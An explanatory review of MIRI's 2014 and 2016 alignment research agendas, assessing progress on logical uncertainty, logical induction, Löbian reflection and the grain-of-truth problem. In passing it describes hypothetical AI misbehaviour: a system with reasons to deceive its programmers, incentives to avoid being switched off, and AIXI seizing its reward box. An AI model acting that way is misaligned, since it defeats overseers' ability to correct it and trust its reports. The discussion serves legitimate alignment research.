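# MIRI's 2014–2016 research problems: which have been solved, recast, dropped or left open

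## What the two lists asked for and how to judge an answer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about those risks. It took its present name and turned mainly to technical research in 2013, according to a 2016 report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded MIRI.

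That research produced two lists of open problems in *alignment*, which means getting an AI system smarter than its makers to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Whether anyone has since solved the problems depends on what would have counted as a solution, and the two lists differ a good deal on that.

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the first list, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI released on 23 December 2014. It poses fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Its original title was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI changed the title in 2016 to help distinguish the first list from the second, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

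Jessica Taylor led the work on the second list and published it in the summer of 2016 with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* surveys eight research areas. MIRI (2016) had announced the project that May in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*. It started from a narrower question than the first list had, asking what would follow if techniques like the machine learning of the time, in which systems learn from data, led all the way to human-level general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein had assumed nothing about when or how such systems would arrive. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch made up half of its tiny team.

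### Why theory came first

MIRI's researchers distrusted testing as the main source of confidence in a system. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate designs and keeps the best, to design an oscillating circuit. One winning design did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would not have anticipated this. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a good test record and a feeling that it will carry over are not enough for a system smarter than its designers, and that somebody has to know why the system works.

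*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) explains how the institute looked for problems. Most AI researchers take something they could do with unlimited computing power and try to make it practical, whereas MIRI looked for things nobody could do even with that much power. It found them by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. For example, suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple and the hardware is no obstacle, but nobody in 2015 could have written the program.

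Soares and Fallenstein kept problems that met four conditions. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could make progress on it immediately, and uncrowded. They left out program verification, though they call it "absolutely crucial", because a lively community was already working on it. A problem also had to bear on aligned systems in particular, more than on intelligent systems in general. Finally, it had to be one that people could not safely hand to an AI, because a system with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design systems without such reasons.

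### The problems

MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the 2016 list, includes a chart of how the two lists overlap. The chart shows ambiguity identification as the same problem on both lists, equates domesticity with impact measures, and marks a rougher match between realistic world-models and environmental goals. Taylor and her co-authors add that corrigibility is part of their last area, averting instrumental incentives.

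| 2014 topic | 2014 problem | Question | Match on the 2016 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What prediction problem faces an agent that its environment contains and computes? | – |
| | Ontology identification | Where in a world-model are the things a goal is about? | Generalizable environmental goals (rough) |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always finds the best action available to an agent? | – |
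| | Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give? | – |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate probabilities over complete logical theories? | – |
| | Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory, and can a limited reasoner approximate them? | – |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about smarter agents without predicting their every action? | – |
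| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust agents that reason as it does, without paradox? | – |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that the agent may itself be dangerously flawed? | Averting instrumental incentives (wider) |
| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? | Averting instrumental incentives (wider) |
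| | Domesticity | How can one safely give an agent an incentive to have a low impact? | Impact measures (nearly the same) |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build layered models from sense data, so that one can find a goal's objects in them? | – |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system find the dimensions that its training data neglects? | Inductive ambiguity identification (same) |
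| | Operator modeling | How can a system model its operator so as to extract the operator's preferences? | – |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What ought one to do when unsure what one ought to do? | – |
| 2016 only | – | How can a system imitate people at complex and difficult tasks? | Robust human imitation |
| | – | How can training produce actions that an overseer can assess accurately? | Informed oversight |
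| | – | How can a classifier learn concepts that leave out freak cases? | Conservative concepts |
| | – | How can a system pursue a goal without trying too hard? | Mild optimization |

An *environmental* goal concerns the state of the world, such as whether there is a sandwich in the room, rather than what the camera shows. An *instrumental* incentive is one that almost any goal creates, such as the incentive to gather resources or to avoid being switched off. Domesticity and impact measures are not quite equivalent, although MIRI puts an equals sign between them. Taylor and colleagues want a penalty that spares intended effects, however large. For example, a system that builds a house for a homeless family should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should leave the family better off for years. The 2014 question does not state that requirement.

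### Concepts that the problems rest on

A *utility function* U gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An agent that maximises expected utility prefers an even chance of utility 12 or 0, which has an expected utility of 6, to a certain utility of 5. This calculation is simple because it leaves out the hard parts. It assumes that the probabilities are given and that "if the agent does a" has a clear meaning, even when the agent is a deterministic program that will certainly do something else.

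Ray Solomonoff proposed a source for the probabilities in 1964. In his method, *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal predictor receives a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be printing the sequence. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simpler explanations start with more of it. The predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with an observed bit. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, then after seeing x the predictor gives the next bit a probability of M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) of being 1. For any computable source of bits, the predictor's total expected squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out this procedure, because no general method can determine whether a given program will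 ever print another bit.

Soares and Fallenstein still value Solomonoff induction as a specification. Any account of an agent learning about the world has to specify which worlds are possible, how likely each one is beforehand, and how to score the agent. Solomonoff specified all three for a predictor that is separate from what it predicts.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2000 to an agent that acts. In each turn *AIXI* sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every policy π, meaning every rule for choosing actions in the light of what has happened so far, and scores it by

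V(π) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · R(q, π),

where the sum runs over all programs q that fit the history and R(q, π) is the total future reward that q would return if the agent followed π. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and calculates again.

AIXI can in principle solve any reward-seeking problem, provided that, in the 2015 essay's illustration, the box that hands out the rewards is indestructible. AIXI uses its hypotheses only to predict reward and never checks them for diamonds or people. If the box can break, AIXI's best plan may well be to prise it open and fix the reward at its maximum. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is also separate from its environment. It is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI itself.

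The other tools come from logic. *Peano arithmetic* is a formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and proof by induction. For any program, there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the program prints 1, so an agent that reasons about arithmetic can reason about programs, including other agents. Because a program can check proofs, Peano arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. □P means "Peano arithmetic proves P", and ⊥ means a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

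*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* states that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses this consistency. The same is true of any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list.

*Löb's theorem* is more general. If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), then it also proves P. The proof uses Gödel's method to build a self-referential sentence S for which Peano arithmetic proves S ↔ (□S → P).

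1. Given □S, the theory derives □(□S → P), and from that □□S → □P.
2. Given □S, it also derives □□S, because it can verify that a proof is a proof.
3. So it proves □S → □P. With the assumption □P → P, it proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the theory has proved S.
5. Since it has proved S, it proves □S, and step 3 then yields P.

When P is ⊥, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second theorem, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, and a theory that proved it would prove a contradiction. This is a problem for an agent that relies on proofs and has to show that whatever its successor proves is true. The agent could try to argue that the successor uses the same sound logic, but that argument needs □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, the agent's own theory can prove □P → P only for sentences it already proves.

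### What would have counted as an answer

Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and precisely why a given practical system should solve it. They concede that work on the "why" must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist, so in their list they mostly ask for exact statements of problems.

Their model is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax, because every step in a calculating machine follows necessarily and no move in chess does. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by drawing the tree of all possible continuations, then working back from the final positions to the best move now. Nobody can build the whole tree, and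 Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion decades later, didn't, but its designers worked with trees and backward search. By the 2014 standard, Shannon's paper is a full success.

That standard allows answers that nobody can run, but some of the questions add limits of their own. An answer to the question about logical priors, for example, must be something "a bounded reasoner can approximate". Hutter and colleagues had already defined a prior with desirable properties, but Soares and Fallenstein do not accept it as an answer because Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no computation can approximate it.

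There is a separate dispute about what such answers are good for, and MIRI's supporters have made different cases for them. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four. The most modest is that the research produces some useful insights along the way. Another is that it makes people less confused about what agents are, as calculus and Newton's laws did for people who wanted to reach the Moon. The two most ambitious cases require a precise theory of rationality. For "precise specification", the theory must be good enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand. For "prediction", it must cover every advanced system, including those that other people build by opaque methods. The same theorem can satisfy the modest cases and fall far short of the ambitious ones, which is a reason to judge each answer by the wording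 of its question rather than by the larger hopes.

Taylor and colleagues ask for methods more than statements. A method must still work on systems far more capable than today's. A method fails if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not being able to think of a particular strategy. They have in mind guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They also reject answers that "work in theory but are prohibitively expensive in practice", a description that fits Solomonoff induction and Shannon's chess player. Ambiguity identification is on both lists, so an uncomputable ideal could solve the 2014 version of the problem without solving the 2016 version.

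Some questions were not yet precise enough to have an answer. Taylor and colleagues admit that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable "conservative concept", or whether the idea corresponds to anything natural. Soares and Fallenstein do not know which properties a good logical prior should have. For such questions, a convincing definition would be a large part of the solution, and a proof about a poor definition would be worth little.

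### Five rulings and four errors

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to judge the first agenda by having five of MIRI's results reviewed. It asked how much progress they represented and how relevant the agenda was to the risks, and its impression was of "relatively limited progress". The results addressed only two of the agenda's six topics, with four on logical uncertainty and one on reflective reasoning, and the strongest result was still unpublished. The rulings below concern only whether each question has been answered, not how relevant it is to the risks.

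- *Solved*: the question, as the agenda words it, has an answer that meets the agenda's own standard.
- *Partly solved*: someone has proved an answer to an idealised or restricted version of the question.
- *Reformulated*: researchers have put a different question in its place and work on that. The ruling then has to include the state of the new question.
- *Abandoned*: a search turns up no active work on the question or on any replacement.
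- *Open*: researchers still work on the question as posed and have no accepted answer.

Under the 2014 standard, an existence proof may be enough to answer the question, but it is easily mistaken for a method that engineers can use. Shannon's paper, for example, appeared about forty-six years before a machine could beat the world chess champion.

A problem can also seem solved because it has a new name. Domesticity became "impact measures". Ambiguity identification closely resembles what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls robustness to distributional change, and Taylor and colleagues regard the underlying technical challenge as the same. Neither new name came with a result. A reader who searches only for the old terms may find nothing and conclude that a problem was abandoned. The many papers under the new terms may also be mistaken for evidence that it was solved.

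Machine learning produces plenty of evidence of good average behaviour, but Taylor and colleagues consider such evidence insufficient because a single error could be one too many in the settings they care about. They reject conformal prediction for this reason. The method gives a set of plausible labels for each case, and under certain assumptions the set contains the right label about 95% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, that leaves about 500 misses. The method also requires that the order of the cases carry no information, and a system whose own actions change what it sees next can easily break that condition.

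Lastly, the fact that an organisation stopped working on a problem does not show that the problem is intractable. MIRI later shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, but people can leave a problem because they lack money, staff or time, or because something else has become more urgent. Sawin and Demski's theorem is evidence of impossibility because it rules out a particular kind of answer, but it covers only one kind of prior and leaves the question open.

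## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Sawin and Demski's theorem belongs to the study of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that has one entrance for a ball and two exits. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of ramps and levers, carries the ball to one of the exits. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory deals with. But someone who has the complete plans may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path would take too long.

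Probability theory cannot describe the uncertainty of a person in that position. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated any digits. Real agents are in the position of the person with the plans whenever they predict what a program will do or where a course of action will lead.

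The 2014 agenda splits the subject into two problems. The first, *Impossible Possibilities*, is about how to describe the worlds a reasoner considers when it is unsure what the machine will do. In some of these worlds, the machine does something that it would not in fact do. Each world is usually defined as a *complete theory*, a consistent set of sentences that settles every question the language can express. Soares and Fallenstein ask how reasoners with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. For the second problem, *Logical Priors*, they ask which probabilities a reasoner should start with, and want a satisfactory prior that a limited reasoner can at least approach.

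### What was known before 2016

The idea of a distribution over complete theories goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Logicians call the resulting assignment of probabilities to sentences *coherent*. It gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. No limited reasoner can be fully coherent, because it would have to know every theorem. As a workaround, Soares and Fallenstein suggest keeping any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discarding it once a contradiction turns up.

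Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 whose probabilities become coherent in the limit of endless computation. But coherence in the limit barely constrains the probabilities at any finite time. For example, a reasoner could be certain that a slow program's output on input 7 is 0, and also certain that it is 1, until the reasoner finishes running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

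Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior that is *non-dogmatic*, meaning that it never gives probability 0 or 1 to a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. They also wanted what is now called *Gaifman inductivity*, which means that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a true general claim ("every number has this property"), its confidence in the claim approaches certainty. They defined a prior with both properties in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no computation can approximate any prior that has both and is even weakly coherent.

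### A stock market for sentences

Five MIRI researchers wrote *Logical Induction*, and three of them (Soares, Taylor and Critch) had helped to write one of the two agendas. The paper treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The paper's definition of a logical inductor has four parts.

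The *deductive process* is a program that releases proved sentences day by day. Dₙ is the finite set released by day n, for example all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The *market* is a program that sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day n.

A *trader* is a program that issues orders each day, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". At prices of 40 and 30 cents, that order costs 60 cents. The trader must compute its order for day n in time polynomial in n, the usual standard of efficiency in computer science. The order may depend on the prices, including that day's, but it must vary continuously with them, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the number of shares.

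The last ingredient is the set of *plausible worlds* on day n. Each one assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. These worlds are very close to the assignments in Soares and Fallenstein's workaround, which look consistent so far.

Now take a trader's total holdings on day n, in cash and shares, and work out their value in each plausible world W. Collecting those values over all days gives the set

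{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n },

where Tᵢ is the trade on day i. The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader may be losing 50 cents a day. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader makes 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither one alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the bundle is worth at least $10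 in every plausible world.

### The price of a distant digit

Let φₙ be the claim that the Ack(n)-th digit of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. φₙ is easy to write down, but Ack grows so fast that the digit soon becomes infeasible to compute. What should the price of φₙ be on day n?

Suppose the market keeps charging 6 cents. A trader can buy a full share at 6 cents or less, buy less as the price rises, and buy nothing at 8 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share at a time, because in some plausible worlds all its unsettled shares are worthless. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader has spent $60 and received about $100 once 1,000 shares have settled. After a million shares, it is about $40,000 ahead. A bad run at the start can cost it only a limited amount, so it exploits the market.

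If the price is 15 cents, a trader can sell instead and make about 5 cents a share. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Much later, when the deductive process reaches the digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1. The result assumes that the digits look random, in the sense that no efficient trader can pick out a subset of these claims in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

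### Why such a market exists

Setting prices is difficult because the traders react to them. For example, a sentence χ might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price would then profit at every price. Requiring trades to vary continuously with price removes the problem. A trader that buys 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p buys less as p rises and makes no trade at exactly 50 cents.

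Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a general construction.

1. Take a single trader and a trial set of prices V. Adjust the price of each sentence φ to V(φ) + T(φ), where T(φ) is the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (negative if it sells), and cut the result off at 0 and 1.
2. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays put under it. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs nothing. It cannot make a profit in any world.
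3. A program may be unable to find those prices exactly, but it can search through all lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.
4. Now combine all efficient traders into one. Make a copy of trader number k for each whole-dollar budget b, shrink the copy's trades whenever it might lose more than b, and give it the weight 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's order is finite. Together, the copies can lose at most $2.
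5. Set each day's prices against this combined trader. If any efficient trader exploited the market, so would one of its budgeted copies, and the combined trader would collect a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, less $2 at most. But it never gains as much as $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had proposed for good reasoning about logic. They designed their logical induction algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that versions of ten more follow.

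| Property | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit P∞(φ) for every φ | Prices settle. If one swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high without end. |
| Coherence in the limit | P∞ is a probability distribution over complete theories consistent with the axioms | Theorems end at 1 and contradictions at 0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. |
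| Early learning of provable patterns | If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 | For large n, the nth theorem is priced close to $1 by day n, however long its proof. |
| Calibration | Among claims priced near p, the proportion of true ones approaches p, if it approaches anything | About 80% of the claims priced at 80 cents turn out true. |
| Non-dogmatism | If the axioms leave φ undecided, P∞(φ) lies strictly between 0 and 1 | A price may jump to $0 or $1 for a while without a proof, but it does not settle there. |
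| Trust in later prices | Roughly, today's price for φ, on the supposition that its later price will exceed p, is at least about p | The market treats its own later prices as better informed. |

Unlike earlier proposals, a logical inductor can learn a pattern well before the individual cases can be checked. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each input separately, by running the program, but not as a general rule. For large enough n, a logical inductor will by day n assign a probability near 1 to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n", even if the run itself would take a billion days. Its probabilities for the three separate outputs will also add up to nearly 1, so it can't keep being nearly certain of two different outputs for the same input, which coherence in the limit allows.

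The trust result makes an exception for sentences like χ. A high later price for such a sentence would be a reason to think it false, so the exact theorem uses gradual thresholds instead of a sharp "exceeds p". The result is clearly relevant to whether an agent can trust its successors, but it concerns a market's trust in its own later prices, which is very different from an agent's trust in another, smarter agent.

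The limiting prices, P∞, also handle ordinary evidence. P∞ assigns every string of observed bits at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff induction's prior, M, gives it. P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete extensions of Peano arithmetic, which M cannot do. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a prior with this feature.

### How far the guarantees reach

Nearly every guarantee about logical inductors concerns what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The same holds for any finite number of days, so a logical inductor's prices could be meaningless for the first trillion days.

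A better design can't supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. We could then test whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price below one of the thresholds after its deadline. One of the two would always turn up, because the price of a non-theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

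The algorithm is also very slow, because it simulates an ever-growing number of traders and finds each day's prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal". They compare the algorithm with Solomonoff induction, as a standard for practical methods to approximate, though unlike Solomonoff induction it is computable. The 2014 agenda's example of success was Shannon's chess player, which was also too slow to use, so by that standard impracticality does not disqualify the algorithm.

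Logical inductors have two limitations that unlimited running time would not fix. A logical inductor does not make decisions, not even about which sentences deserve more computing time. It also gives each sentence a single probability, produced by the combined influence of many traders, with no record of which argument supports it. Later researchers have worked on both limitations.

### Decisions and arguments

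*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals with decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices, which may include bets on remote digits of π. Each efficiently computable hypothesis recommends an option and predicts a reward. Roughly, the agent counts as rational if it tests every such hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield at least the reward predicted. The paper proves that such an agent learns to value a lottery at its average payout if the payouts look random. The theory requires good choices instead of good probabilities, so it extends the approach of logical induction but does not improve the prior.

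The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, works on the missing arguments. Christiano had proposed a logical prior in 2014, which Soares and Fallenstein did not find fully satisfactory. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each later change in the estimate can be traced to a particular argument. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the exact sum.

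Nobody had such an algorithm for expressions in general, and much of the paper is about what to require of one. The leading idea is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

so the estimate of a better-informed estimate should equal the present one. Christiano and colleagues admit that an estimator could cheat by treating expressions of this form as a special case. They therefore also try a more objective test, which is whether the errors average out over a known range of problems. For one such problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) kind is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, a task that computer scientists believe has no efficient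 method. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some conditions. So the 2024 paper leaves a clearer question than the 2014 agenda had, and also a proof that one natural way of answering it is too expensive.

### The limits of a computable prior

Logical inductors avoid Sawin and Demski's theorem by giving up Gaifman inductivity. The consistency of Peano arithmetic, the general claim that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, shows what is lost. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's day-n price for "there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows. Yet its price for the general claim converges to less than $1, because the axioms leave the claim undecided and a non-dogmatic market never becomes certain of an undecided claim, even in the limit. A mathematician who has checked that many cases might reasonably want to be more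 confident in the general claim.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give a reason to think that this trade-off is unavoidable. They start from a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth about the ordinary whole numbers has probability 1 and the probability of a general claim is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases are all true. If a formula of arithmetic could define such probabilities, another formula could pick out the arithmetical sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true ones. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true sentences. The probabilities therefore cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed.

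Mercier and colleagues then stop considering only the ordinary whole numbers and base the probabilities on what is provable. This makes some priors definable, but still not computable. Similarly, no program can compute P∞, the limit of a logical inductor, outright, but a program can approach it indefinitely without being able to determine how close it is. The 2014 agenda asked only for a prior that a reasoner can approximate, so the 2026 result does not overturn the 2016 one. It does suggest that a fully computable prior is the wrong goal.

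Logical induction is still the standard reference on the subject. In a September 2026 survey, the mathematician Lionel Levine presents it as "one answer" to logical uncertainty (Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*). He also reports machine-checked proofs in a neighbouring area, on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, but cites none for logical induction.

### Rulings

Garrabrant and colleagues called their work "a partial solution" to the problem of managing logical uncertainty. That is a fair description for the whole problem, but the two questions on the 2014 list are narrower.

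- *Impossible Possibilities* is solved, because a logical inductor is a computable procedure that provably approaches a distribution over complete theories and learns to respect logical relationships along the way, and the agenda did not require that anyone could afford to run it.
- *Logical Priors* is partly solved, because P∞ is a prior that a program can approach and that has most of the properties people had asked for, but no program can tell how close it has come, and nobody has settled whether a prior without Gaifman inductivity is satisfactory.

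## Agents that predict agents as powerful as themselves

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, most of which are true or false regardless of those probabilities. Other agents are harder to predict, because what they do may depend on what they expect the predictor to do.

Game theorists met this difficulty well before MIRI did. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the other's *strategy*, the complete rule for picking a move after any history of play. Players start with a prior over the other's strategies, update it after every round and choose a strategy with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. The priors contain a *grain of truth* if each one gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer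 proved that players with such priors eventually predict each other accurately and play a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which of its strategies other players use. If the class lacks these replies, players who reason well will do things their opponents have ruled out.

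### Best replies that leave the class

Some small classes of strategies contain the best replies to their own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round t or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first, which is a strategy of the same kind. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) is added, the class no longer contains the best reply.

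*Matching pennies* shows the problem more plainly. Two players each lay down a coin, and the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. Suppose each believes the other chooses by tossing a coin of unknown bias. If the first player estimates a 53% chance of heads, the best reply is to play heads with certainty. The second player reasons the same way, so neither is tossing a coin, although each is sure the other is. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one.

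AIXI has the same defect, since its hypotheses are all computable and none of them fits a second AIXI. A larger class of hypotheses does not help. Suppose the hypotheses may use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop. The original AIXI's predictions can then be computed with the oracle, but an ideal predictor for the larger class needs a still stronger device. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle.

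Some theorems suggested that no large class could work. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. The 2003 paper gives a clearer argument. Any strategy that player 1 might use has an "evil twin", which is a strategy for player 2. If player 1 learned to predict the twin's moves, player 1 would see that the original strategy was a mistake. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a fixed sequence of heads and tails is the sequence that beats it every time. If players believe that any of the evil twins might be played and can learn to predict them, no strategy in the class is a best reply. This holds even if players randomise and settle for nearly best replies.

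Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, made no assumption about beliefs or methods of learning. In their version of matching pennies the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. If a player is sure to play heads, or sure to play tails, a good predictor on the other side exploits it, so accurate prediction on both sides requires somebody to randomise. But a rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly equal value. If player B expects heads from A with probability 0.127, B's tastes have to satisfy

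0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake).

When the utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, an exact tie has probability zero for this prediction and for each of the finitely many others that B could hold at that point. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead, and conclude that in some games, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the opponent.

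Hutter listed the grain-of-truth problem among open questions in 2009. The 2014 agenda does not list it by name, but it is part of naturalized induction, which the agenda places under realistic world-models. The problem concerns only which worlds an agent should consider possible when those worlds contain other agents as capable as itself. It does not cover how an agent should model its own computation and the hardware that runs it.

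### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way round the regress by letting an oracle answer some questions at random. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that may toss coins and may call the same oracle, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It means, roughly, "Does M output 1 with a probability above p?" An oracle is *reflective* if its answers satisfy these conditions for every M that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1:

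- if P(M outputs 1) > p, the answer is 1;
- if P(M outputs 1) < p, the answer is 0;
- if P(M outputs 1) = p, the answer may be 1 with any probability.

A program L can query (L, ½) and output the opposite of the answer. A deterministic oracle would be wrong whichever answer it gave. If a reflective oracle answers 1 with probability a, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below ½, L would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and a would be 1, a contradiction. A value above ½ fails in the same way. At a = ½ there is no contradiction.

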